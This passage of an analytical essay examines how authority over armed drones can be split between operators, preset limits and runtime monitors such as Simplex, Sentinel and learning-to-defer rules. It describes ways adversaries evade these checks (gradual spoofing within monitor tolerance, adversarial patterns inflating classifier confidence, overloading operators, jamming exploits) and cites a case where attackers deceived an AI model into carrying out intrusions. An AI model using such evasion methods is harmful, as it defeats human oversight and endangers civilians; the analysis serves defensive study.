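Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Devitt thinks that changing the speed of events in simulation would let people deliberate about actions they couldn't follow in real time. A 29-second missile attack could take ten minutes, with a pause after each step, and a month of an underwater drone's patrol could take an hour. Devitt adds that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and is not fully responsible for the result. Someone would therefore have to tell the commander that the drone can't recognise a school missing from its list.

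Australia already spreads control over several stages. According to Devitt's summary, its 2019 statement covers design, testing, training, the government's decision to deploy a weapon, and the rules for each use, and it requires an auditable record throughout. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, as well as advance limits.

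Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also gives reason for caution. There is a lot of evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind or depart from the authorised actions. This is a fair answer when the software works as intended. But if an attacker has compromised the last update, the machine may well depart from those actions, and no one could tell from the signed directive.

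The information behind a directive also goes out of date. Suppose the drone's area contains 200 sites, each with a 1% chance per year of changing from one use to another. If the records are five years old, about 200 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or 10, are now wrong. A week of discussion would not reveal which ten, but new photographs might. Deciding early gives people time to look for such errors, which an operator with 30 seconds does not have, but this helps only if somebody does look and the drone flies soon afterwards.

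### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses its link follows the fallback its designers chose. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, lands itself at an emergency airfield, according to Technology and Society. An armed drone has more possible fallbacks, and an opponent who learns which one it uses can plan for it.

| Fallback | Why a designer might choose it | How an opponent could exploit it |
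|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not protect the target | Jam the radio so that nobody can call off the attack, then send a false position or put out decoys |
| Loiter | The link may return, and the drone attacks nothing while it waits | Keep jamming until the fuel runs out, or shoot at a drone that flies predictable circles |
| Return to base | The force keeps the drone, and the risk to bystanders is low | Turn back every drone with a jammer, follow one home to find the base, or send a false position so that it lands elsewhere |
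| Self-destruct | The enemy cannot capture the drone and study its software | Use a jammer to destroy the whole fleet, or bring wreckage down on people below |

The last column is based on how each fallback works and doesn't show how often opponents have succeeded. Still, it suggests that no single choice is safe. Returning to base protects bystanders best, but ten minutes of jamming could send all 40 drones in a fleet home. Continuing is the most dangerous choice when the data may be corrupted, because an opponent who can jam the radio may also be able to send false navigation signals, and the person who might have noticed that the roads don't match the map can no longer intervene.

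Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operators may still attack, but only targets that an operator has already selected. If an operator approves launcher A and the radio link then fails, the drone may attack A but not launcher B, which it finds a minute later. In effect, the rule forbids designers from adding a mode in which the drone approves its own targets after losing contact.

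The rule does not address approvals that go out of date, which can happen within minutes. If launcher A drives off and a bus parks in its place, a drone that flies to the coordinates will hit the bus, and a drone that searches nearby for another launcher is choosing a new target. One remedy is to have approvals expire after, say, 90 seconds unless the operator renews them. The rule also covers only semi-autonomous weapons. A drone with a human on the loop may already select targets without an operator's input, so the rule does not stop it from doing so when the link fails.

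### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Jamming in Ukraine has made this a practical problem. Small attack drones often lose their radio link near the end of the flight, when they come close to a jammer or drop behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the operator picks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone then locks on to the target's image and steers itself the rest of the way. Terminal guidance fits within the American lost-link rule because a person has chosen the particular target.

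Schraagen reports that some AI-controlled drones in that war can also identify and attack military objects independently. He cites a 2023 claim by *New Scientist* that Ukraine's use of one in autonomous attack mode was the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". This is second-hand evidence that such drones have been used, and it does not show how often they hit a target or hit the wrong one.

A high hit rate would not settle the second question either. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 70 of every 100 drones before impact. If remotely flown drones always miss without a link and hit 60% of the time with one, they score 18 hits. If drones with terminal guidance hit 60% of the time with or without a link, they score 60. The hit rate more than triples, even though the drones are no better at telling a launcher from a bus. A drone that follows and strikes an ambulance also counts as a hit unless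 someone checks what was there. The count may also be inflated, because the units and manufacturers that count hits may want funding for more drones, and failed attacks often leave no video. A useful figure would cover every drone launched, with details of how much jamming each one met and a separate count of attacks on the wrong objects.

Technology that carries out a person's choice of target after the link fails is much easier to justify than technology that chooses the target. Terminal guidance can steer a drone to a target a person has chosen without selecting any itself, so even an excellent hit rate from Ukraine would be weak evidence for letting drones search for targets by themselves.

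### American policy since April 2026

American planners seem persuaded by the argument from speed. A new chapter in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, which NDTV quotes, says faster wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which it doesn't provide. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

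The Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is only just compatible with the doctrine, because the statement is about the present rather than the possible future the chapter describes, and because the Pentagon can decide which decisions count as "critical". The statement may even be literally true of a navy that uses close-in weapons, since, as Schraagen points out, those choose targets without any AI.

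The doctrine makes one suggestion that would help with corrupted data, which is that AI could confirm information about a target by comparing it across several platforms. This would not catch an error if the platforms drew on the same old record. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might also check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. A public map could well show a school that is missing from a military record.

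The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set the 90-day limit for updating Directive 3000.09, so the new rules for weapons were due by 3 September. It also requires an annual review. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Less testing would be especially damaging to preset limits, because there is no person approving each attack who might catch what the tests missed. The disputed definitions also matter, because the lost-link rule depends on which weapons count as semi-autonomous.

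### Limits that still work when the software does not

Software acting on data usually enforces each line of the drone's directive. Spoofing can defeat the boundary check, and a coding error can defeat the check on protected sites. An attacker who can rewrite the code can remove the limit of two attacks, allowing the drone to attack until it runs out of missiles. The commander's decision may have been excellent, but the machine no longer behaves as it did at the time.

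In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, describes part of this problem as an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can step in. If a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can react, nobody really authorised it. Oktenli doesn't rely on the machine's own restraint, and a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025 shows why. The attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of an intrusion against about 30 organisations.

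Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism, outside the AI model, to decide whether an action has permission. Ideally, part of it would sit in hardware that the model can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a set time for permission and abort if none arrived. He also observes that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which is a good reason to limit the total number of attacks as well as check each one.

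He supports preset limits only in part, because he would still require a person to approve a strike that risked irreversible harm near protected civilian infrastructure. His rule of aborting by default also suits some weapons better than others. A launcher escapes if the drone aborts, but the missile hits the ship if the ship's defences abort after 2.7 seconds. The essay has no test results, so it is unclear how well the design would resist a determined attacker.

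Some limits need hardly any software. A quartz timer that cuts power to the weapon release will be wrong by less than a tenth of a second after 40 minutes, and false satellite signals can't affect it unless it takes its time from satellites. A drone with enough battery for 20 kilometres can't reach a town 35 kilometres away, even if its navigation receiver is giving a false position, and a drone with two missiles can't attack three times. Attackers could still tamper with the timer in the factory, but it is far easier to inspect than a classifier with millions of parameters.

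These limits reduce the harm that an error can do, the *c* in *e* × *c*, but do not make errors rarer. They are particularly useful against an opponent who tries to cause errors where the damage would be greatest, because they reduce how much damage the opponent can do.

A few limits on the type of target can be almost as simple. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so a naval gun that ignores anything slower than 500 will not fire at one as long as its radar measures speed correctly. A friendly missile might still fit the profile. But the drone has to rely on its classifier to distinguish a launcher from a bus, because no timer or speed limit can do that. A position limit is also harder to protect. The drone can compare its satellite position with its own estimate, perhaps through a run-time monitor, but the estimate grows less accurate the longer it flies.

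Even perfect enforcement wouldn't correct a limit drawn in the wrong place. A boundary drawn from the old images of Minab, for instance, would have included the school.

Preset limits are much easier to defend for a ship's gun in the open sea than for a drone over a city. In an empty desert, a force might reasonably send out a drone with a 40-minute timer, two missiles and no town in range, and accept that it will sometimes destroy the wrong vehicle. Over a city, a drone with the same timer and missiles could still attack twice if its classifier mistook something else, such as a school bus, for a launcher.

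## The view that authority should follow current evidence of reliability

Requiring approval for each attack and setting limits in advance both assign authority before the drone takes off. Supporters of a third view think that is too early, because nobody knows at take-off whether an enemy will spoof the navigation signal or how tired the operator will be by the fortieth target. They would shift authority during the mission. The machine would act while there is good evidence that its data and software are sound, the operator would take over when that evidence weakens, and the drone would hold fire or fly home when neither the machine nor the operator looks reliable.

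Under this view, neither people nor machines have fixed authority. In *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), the US Army Research Laboratory announced a framework that treats a person as "a special class of sensor" who no longer always has the final say. The system gives more weight to whichever source is better suited to the task at that moment. Amar Marathe, one of the researchers, argued that engineers treat people as a failsafe for weak automation even though fatigue and lapses of attention cause skilled people to make mistakes too. The laboratory still calls the human the central authority, which is hard to reconcile with a system that can discount a human's decision. It reports significantly better joint performance in simulations but gives no figures.

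### What each choice costs

A short calculation shows why the best decision-maker might change during a flight. All the figures are invented for illustration. Let *q* be the chance that the data behind a proposed attack is corrupted. Acting on bad data costs *L* = 100, stopping when the data was good costs *M* = 20, and waiting for the operator costs *D* = 1. The operator catches corruption with probability *h* and wrongly stops a good attack with probability *f* = 0.1. The expected losses are then

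- *qL* if the machine acts,
- *D* + *q*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fM* if the operator decides,
- (1 − *q*)*M* under the fallback.

| Chance of corruption, *q* | Machine acts | Operator decides, *h* = 0.6 | Operator decides, *h* = 0.1 | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.20 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.40 | 40.0 | 18.2 | 38.2 | 12.0 |

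With *h* = 0.6, the machine is the best choice when *q* is below about 0.05, the operator is best from there up to about 0.29, and the fallback is best above that. An operator who sees the same bad feed as the machine might catch only one corrupted case in ten (*h* = 0.1). In that case the operator is never the best choice, and the fallback is better than the machine once *q* exceeds about 0.17. The operator is the best choice at some values of *q* only if *h* is above 0.16.

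The fallback is better than the machine when *q* is greater than *M* / (*L* + *M*), so the choice also depends on the weapon. *M* is higher for a ship's gun, because if the gun wrongly holds fire, the missile hits the ship. Raising *M* to 300 moves the threshold from 0.17 to 0.75, and the crew should let the gun fire even when the data is more likely bad than good, as long as *q* is below that threshold.

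The calculation requires a value for *q*, which nobody can measure directly. Three research designs address this problem differently. One checks whether the system is approaching a safety limit, another estimates whether an attack is under way, and the third assumes a worst-case attacker and focuses on making *h* as high as possible.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that this Simplex architecture combines two algorithms to give a system the safety of one and the features of the other. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance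 Safety* (2025).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose there is a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one proved correct. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. The checker then confirms that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program fails the check or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, and it arrives quickly whenever the fast program works.

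Flight commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular turn is correct. The run-time monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller, which may use machine learning, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would leave the drone.
3. If the simple controller could keep the drone safe from there, the command goes through, even if it looks odd.
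4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command, and the simple controller takes over.
5. The monitor can hand control back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres a second and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Its tightest turn has a radius of 30² / 5, or 180 metres, so the simple controller needs that much room to turn away if the drone is heading straight for the edge of its permitted area. A monitor that checks once a second must allow another 30 metres for travel between checks, so it switches to the simple controller when less than 210 metres remain. Until then, the monitor does not restrict the complex controller.

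Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex and adjusts to a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and if the simple parts run on time and withstand every fault the designers assumed could occur. Sha's group planned to put the simple controller directly into a programmable chip so that faults in the operating system could not affect it.

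Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. By the same reasoning, the drone should check an operator's "approve" against its limits, just as it checks the classifier's label. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the rule to learned controllers. The controller proposes actions, but its authority to affect the physical system depends on the monitor.

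This approach depends on the switching rule, which engineers have to design anew for each system. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the rule has to be safe without giving up too much performance. Checks that look only one control step ahead need little computation, but they rely on an earlier analysis of what the simple controller can recover from. If that analysis underestimates the controller, the checks become overcautious. For example, if the drone's designers assumed only half its real turning ability, the monitor would turn it back 180 metres sooner than necessary.

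Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, try to reduce this caution in self-driving cars in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). In an earlier design, a verified program looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and brakes to a full stop if the car's machine-learning software misses one. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. But it also brakes for objects in the next lane. The new design lets the program use lane markings found by the machine-learning software to ignore obstacles that are well out of the way.

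Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor that uses it keeps the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not feed into each other. The monitor must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then make both the detector and the monitor fail.

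The proof also shows that the borrowed information, which reduces needless braking, gives the car less protection when both detectors fail. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the chances that a lane fault and an obstacle fault reach the car's planner, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The chance that the car misbehaves is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no monitor, *f*₁ with the older monitor and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new one. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are all 50%, the results are 75%, 50% and 62.5%.

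An armed force facing an enemy needs stronger independence than this. The lane and obstacle detectors can use the same sensors, and Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works and that no signal is corrupt. Spoofing violates that assumption, because the drone's boundary monitor would measure the distance to the edge from the false position.

Simplex also needs a limit that simple software can check. The car's monitor can establish that an obstacle exists, but not what it is. The drone's monitor likewise could not tell a bus from a launcher.

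### A second computer that looks for attacks

In the Simplex examples, the monitor mainly guards against bad commands. Researchers at the University of Virginia designed a monitor called Sentinel that looks for signs of an attack and then helps a person respond. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot who uses small drones to search a battlefield for casualties. An enemy has hidden malicious code in the control software, and it secretly changes a drone's waypoints. At the same time, an attack on the ground display hides that the drone is off course.

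Sentinel runs on a computer separate from the ground control system. It estimates the likelihood of an attack from the drone's telemetry, the data about its position and condition. If the control data is inconsistent, Sentinel alerts the pilot and identifies the damaged part. It also makes a first response by itself, such as changing the display to show the pilot the drone's updated path.

The pilot then chooses how to recover. Sentinel might suggest resetting the navigation software and reloading the original flight plan, loading a different plan, or switching to manual guidance. For some options it predicts how many minutes recovery will take and what share of the drone's functions will work afterwards, each with a margin of error. The pilot can run a test before relying on the repair. The pilot can also land the drone, call in another one, ignore the alert, or do something Sentinel did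 not suggest.

The margins of error can change the decision. Suppose the drone has 20 minutes of battery left and needs 10 to finish the search. Reloading the flight plan would restore 95% of its functions in 8 minutes, give or take 5. That leaves 12 minutes if the estimate is right but only 7 in the worst case, too few to finish the search. Manual guidance might restore only 60% of the functions, but it would take one minute, so a pilot who has to finish the search might sensibly choose it.

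Sentinel moves authority from the suspect guidance software to the pilot, and a small automatic step saves time. The researchers allowed for errors in Sentinel's evidence. Of the 12 scenarios planned for their first experiment, three had a false alert and three had an attack that triggered no alert.

The design is suited to detecting attacks that make the system's own data inconsistent, such as secretly altered waypoints. It would not detect the old record in the mission file, because the flight plan, the waypoints and the map would all agree on the school's coordinates. An attacker who could falsify the telemetry before it reached Sentinel might also escape detection.

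### When to ask where the drone is

An attacker can spoof a drone so gradually that automatic checks don't detect it. An operator can still catch this by comparing the camera picture with the map, but can't do so continuously while supervising several drones. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues at Duke University worked out when the software should prompt the operator to make this comparison and which route the drone should take beforehand (*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, 2019).

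The model is a stochastic game, in which players take turns and chance decides some of the outcomes. The map is a grid of squares, and the game tracks both the drone's estimated position and its true position.

- The drone moves one square, which changes its believed position.
- The attacker changes the true position by a slightly different move. If the drone heads north, the attacker can send it north, north-east or north-west, because a sharper deviation would set off an alarm.
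- At a chosen moment, the software asks the operator for a location check. The chance that the operator gets it right depends on both positions.
- After a correct check, the drone updates its believed position to match the true one. Otherwise it flies on or asks again.

The drone's position becomes less certain with every move. After *n* moves north, the attacker may have pushed it up to *n* squares to either side, so there are 2*n* + 1 possible positions, or 13 after six moves.

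The drone can't see the attacker's moves, so it can't follow a plan that depends on them. The Duke team therefore changed the order of play. The drone makes a series of moves first, the model stores them, and the attacker then responds to each one. The resulting plan has to work whatever the attacker does.

The software also needs to predict where people are likely to be fooled. The researchers asked participants to rate how similar 100 pairs of locations looked, then trained a model to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. The drone can then take a route on which the places an attacker could push it towards look different from the places it should be passing. A motorway junction beside a river is a better place for a check than a stretch of desert, which looks much like the desert around it.

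In one case study on a 10-by-10 grid, the guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew farther without one. Checking after six moves added less distance than checking slightly earlier or later. Against the worst possible attack, the protocol could guarantee a nonzero chance of reaching the target only if the operator made more than four checks and the attacker did nothing during the first stretch of the flight.

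Planning eight moves ahead produced more than two million possible states and took over 90 minutes to set up, so a force would have to do most of this work before take-off. The model also leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and it assumes that repeating a check does not change the chance of getting it right. An operator who has mistaken one suburb for another may well do so again a minute later, so several checks may be worth less than the model implies.

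Unlike Sentinel, the Duke protocol does not need an estimate of *q*. It assumes a capable attacker and is designed to raise *h* by choosing the best time and place to ask the operator. The operator's role is similar to the one the Army researchers described, a sensor that the system consults when the answer is likely to be useful.

### Machines that overrule pilots

Some fighter aircraft already take control from the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance in 2014. A computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It is meant for pilots who have blacked out or become disoriented, and it waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying.

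A system that automatically pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground is much like Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It too relies on data that can be wrong, and a bad terrain map or position could cause it to fail to detect a hill or pull up without need. But pulling up without need is usually a mild mistake, while hitting the ground is usually fatal. The system is therefore weak support for letting a machine overrule an operator who has refused an attack, because a mistaken override would cause harm. It is a closer parallel to a machine that blocks an attack the operator has approved.

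Airline pilots have long disputed overrides, even those meant to protect the aircraft. Aviation Today (1999) compared Boeing's "soft" limits, which a pilot can exceed in an emergency, with the "hard" limits on Airbus aircraft. Ron Rogers, an Airbus captain, accepted that pulling too hard can damage the aircraft's structure, but said the structure is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". A hard limit protects against a confused pilot, but it also stops a competent pilot from choosing the lesser of two dangers when the designers didn't foresee both occurring together.

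### Handing over in the middle of a problem

An operator who is suddenly given authority must also deal with the problem that caused the handover. Kim and colleagues say earlier work at Virginia found that operators without special preparation could not respond to a detected cyberattack in time or choose reliably among the solutions. These operators were unfamiliar with the attacks, the recovery tools and how an enemy might react to a repair.

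The design of the Boeing 737 MAX left pilots little time to correct a fault. Its automatic system, MCAS, could wrongly push the nose down and contributed to two fatal crashes. According to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), pilots of earlier Boeing aircraft could stop a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down, just by moving the control column. On the MAX, they also had to use the electric trim switches within the same three seconds.

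In the expected-loss calculation, confusion raises *D*. Even with *h* = 0.6, the operator is never the best choice once *D* exceeds about 8.3. Confusion would probably also lower *h*, so the true limit may be lower.

Designers can make handovers less sudden. The Duke protocol schedules its location checks, so the operator expects them. In *Synergistic Simplex*, when the machine-learning software proposes an action that would break a limit, the monitor first sends it that limit and requests a new plan. The monitor takes over only if the new plan also fails. Training would also help.

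Handing authority to the operator doesn't help if there is too little time to use it. If the monitor raises the alarm 12 seconds before the weapon hits and the operator needs 20 seconds to understand it, the operator can't make an informed decision before impact. In that case, the weapon should break off the attack by itself if it can.

### Attacks on the choice of who decides

If authority follows evidence of reliability, an enemy has a reason to falsify that evidence. Suppose the real chance of corruption in the calculation is 0.4, but careful spoofing keeps the estimate at 0.02. The system lets the drone act, with an expected loss of 40, when the fallback has an expected loss of 12. The enemy can also fake signs of corruption. If the real chance is 0.02 but the estimate is 0.4, the drone goes home, with an expected loss of 19.6 instead of 2.

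Research on "learning to defer" shows how such an attack could work in software. These systems learn both to answer a question and to decide when to pass it to a person. In the standard version, the system defers when the person's estimated chance of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence in its own answer. An enemy can exploit this rule by making the model overconfident. For example, a pattern painted on the roof of a bus might cause the classifier to label the bus a launcher with 97% confidence. If the operator is right 90% of the time, the system keeps the decision.

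*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a human expert's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy is falling. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly identified as healthy, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In tests with simulated experts, the system performed better than a version that ignored time.

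Using it in war would be difficult. The system learns whether the person was right only in cases that it passed on and somebody later verified. Mou and colleagues also test feedback that arrives late, contains errors or never arrives, and all three are likely after an air strike. They assume that only the person's reliability changes while the task stays the same, but an enemy can change the task, for example by starting to paint buses.

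In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a separate rule that assigned each picture to a model or one of three simulated experts. The experts were right 94% of the time on the categories assigned to them, but one was weak because it had only a few. The attacker made small changes to a picture so that the rule assigned it to the wrong decision-maker, while the model's and the experts' own answers stayed the same.

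| Test with 100 categories of picture | Accuracy with the standard rule | Accuracy with the hardened rule |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that misdirects pictures | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends pictures to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

So a force could have a good classifier and a good operator and still get terrible decisions if the wrong one keeps deciding. The hardened rule helps a great deal, though it lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points when there was no attack. The loss was smaller in an object-detection test, where the hardened rule scored 43.9 without an attack, compared with 44.4 for the standard rule. Under attack, the hardened rule scored 39.0 and the standard rule 9.7.

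These results come from standard research datasets, and the experts were programs. The attacker in the experiments could also alter the digital image directly. For a real enemy, that is harder than painting a roof, unless the enemy has access to the drone's software or video link. But the weakness is unlikely to be limited to one kind of system. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a follow-up on the robustness of one-stage systems, which train the model and the deferral rule together.

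Montreuil and colleagues warn that attackers could also overload a decision-maker. Suppose that 12 drones propose 120 targets an hour and the rule normally sends a tenth of them to the operator, who has five minutes for each. If an attack causes all 120 to be sent, the operator has formal authority over more targets but only 30 seconds for each, and so is much less able to use that authority.

Supporters of moving authority can reply that the other approaches are also vulnerable, since an enemy can deceive an operator who approves every attack or corrupt the software that enforces preset limits. They can also propose putting the monitor on separate hardware with its own sensors, so that corrupting the drone's main computer does not corrupt the evidence about it.

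A better reply is to let automatic changes during a mission restrict the machine's authority but never expand it. The operator starts in charge, and signs of corruption can lock the weapon or send the drone home. Even if no such signs appear, the machine still needs approval to attack, and only a person with fresh, independent information can undo the lock. Simplex as usually described is more permissive, because the monitor can return control by itself once the system looks stable, which an attacker could try to fake.

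The one-way rule weakens the original claim because the machine can no longer gain authority by performing well. An enemy can still use false alarms to send drones home. The rule's value against hidden corruption depends on the operator. If *q* is really 0.4 and the attacker hides every sign of it, the loss is 18.2 with an operator with *h* = 0.6 in charge, compared with 40 for the machine. With *h* = 0.1 the loss is 38.2, so the rule is hardly worth having unless the operator has a source of information that the attacker has not reached.

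## The view that force should not be delegated to systems that cannot be shown reliable

Each way of dividing authority relies on something the enemy has not compromised. Approval works if the operator has information from outside the system, preset limits work if the hardware that enforces them is sound, and moving authority works if the monitor's evidence is genuine. Supporters of a fourth view argue that when a military cannot show that any of these conditions holds, it should not delegate the decision to use force to the system.

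Their best argument is that an opponent adapts. Suppose a force worries about a poisoned classifier and adds an operator who checks each target against a map. The enemy then has a reason to falsify the map. If the force adds a monitor that compares the satellite position with the drone's own estimate, the enemy can falsify the satellite position gradually enough to stay within the monitor's tolerance. Each check helps until the enemy learns how it works, and the force may not find out when that happens. Giving the decision to somebody else doesn't correct false inputs or remove a backdoor from the code.

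The invented losses from the expected-loss calculation (100 for acting on corrupted data, 20 for needlessly holding fire) can illustrate this view. A cautious commander with no estimate of *q*, the chance of corruption, might compare the worst outcome of each choice.

| Choice | When it does worst | Expected loss then |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | Data certainly corrupted | 100 |
| Operator decides, catching 10% of corruption | Data certainly corrupted | 91 |
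| Operator decides, catching 60% of corruption | Data certainly corrupted | 41 |
| Nobody attacks | Data certainly good | 20 |

By this standard, not attacking is the best choice. The standard is extreme, because an enemy rarely manages to corrupt everything. A force needs to show only that *q* stays below the threshold of about 17%, not that it is zero. But a good record in trials is weak evidence that *q* will stay that low while an enemy is trying to raise it.

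### Failures that never appeared in testing

*Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how data failures affect autonomous military systems. It starts from the premise that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample engineers use to build and check a system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

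Soldiers can watch for a sensor fault if testing has revealed it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and nobody tested it near radiators, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Errors can also pass from one system to the next. Holland Michel describes a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on that rating might not know it was wrong or have time to check it. The drone need not be armed, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

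Popular Science says the report is meant to help policymakers understand these risks, which is a more modest aim than campaigning for a ban. The report supports the premise that some failures cannot be anticipated with existing tests, but someone who accepts that premise could still prefer tighter limits to a ban.

### A ban, a moratorium or a refusal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also supports a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. Armed forces could use the remaining autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles,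 tanks, military radars and warships.

Restricting targets to such objects partly protects against outdated data. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the decision and the impact.

The drone that hunts missile launchers could therefore be legal under the ICRC's proposal, provided its users could anticipate and limit its effects. With a poisoned classifier, the drone would not meet that condition, but users who didn't know about the poisoning would believe it did.

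Better reliability would not remove all the ICRC's objections to weapons that target people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without significant risk to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, says that people meaningfully control a weapon only if they adequately understand its effects, which depends partly on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument in 2026.

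A moratorium would stop the use of these weapons only until someone showed they were reliable. Its supporters would have to say what evidence would end it, and how long that evidence would stay valid once the enemy changed methods or the manufacturer changed the software. The certification scheme in Technology and Society comes close to a moratorium on machine-learning weapons that find moving targets.

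The narrowest version of this view would bar only general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, from deciding on attacks. A developer could refuse to allow this use on the ground that nobody has shown a model built for thousands of tasks to be reliable at this one. The restriction would not apply to a ship's gun or the drone's purpose-built classifier. It might not even keep the model out of targeting, since a model can help draw up a list of targets without ever ordering an attack. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven during the Iran war, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over safety guardrails.

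### Five seconds to decide

Much of *Hands on the Trigger* reads like an argument for a ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a model can give confident wrong answers in a place unlike the one it was trained for. Maven's image recognition, for example, was trained on data gathered mainly in Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until new satellite images of Ukraine were added to the training data. The group also says that neither the operator nor the system can detect poisoned training data in real time. It concludes that nobody can rely on current technology to make lethal decisions unless a person is in a position to interrupt it.

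The proposed remedy is much milder. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. Suppliers would also have to demonstrate robustness and other qualities before winning a contract. They would have to deliver a document listing gaps in the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

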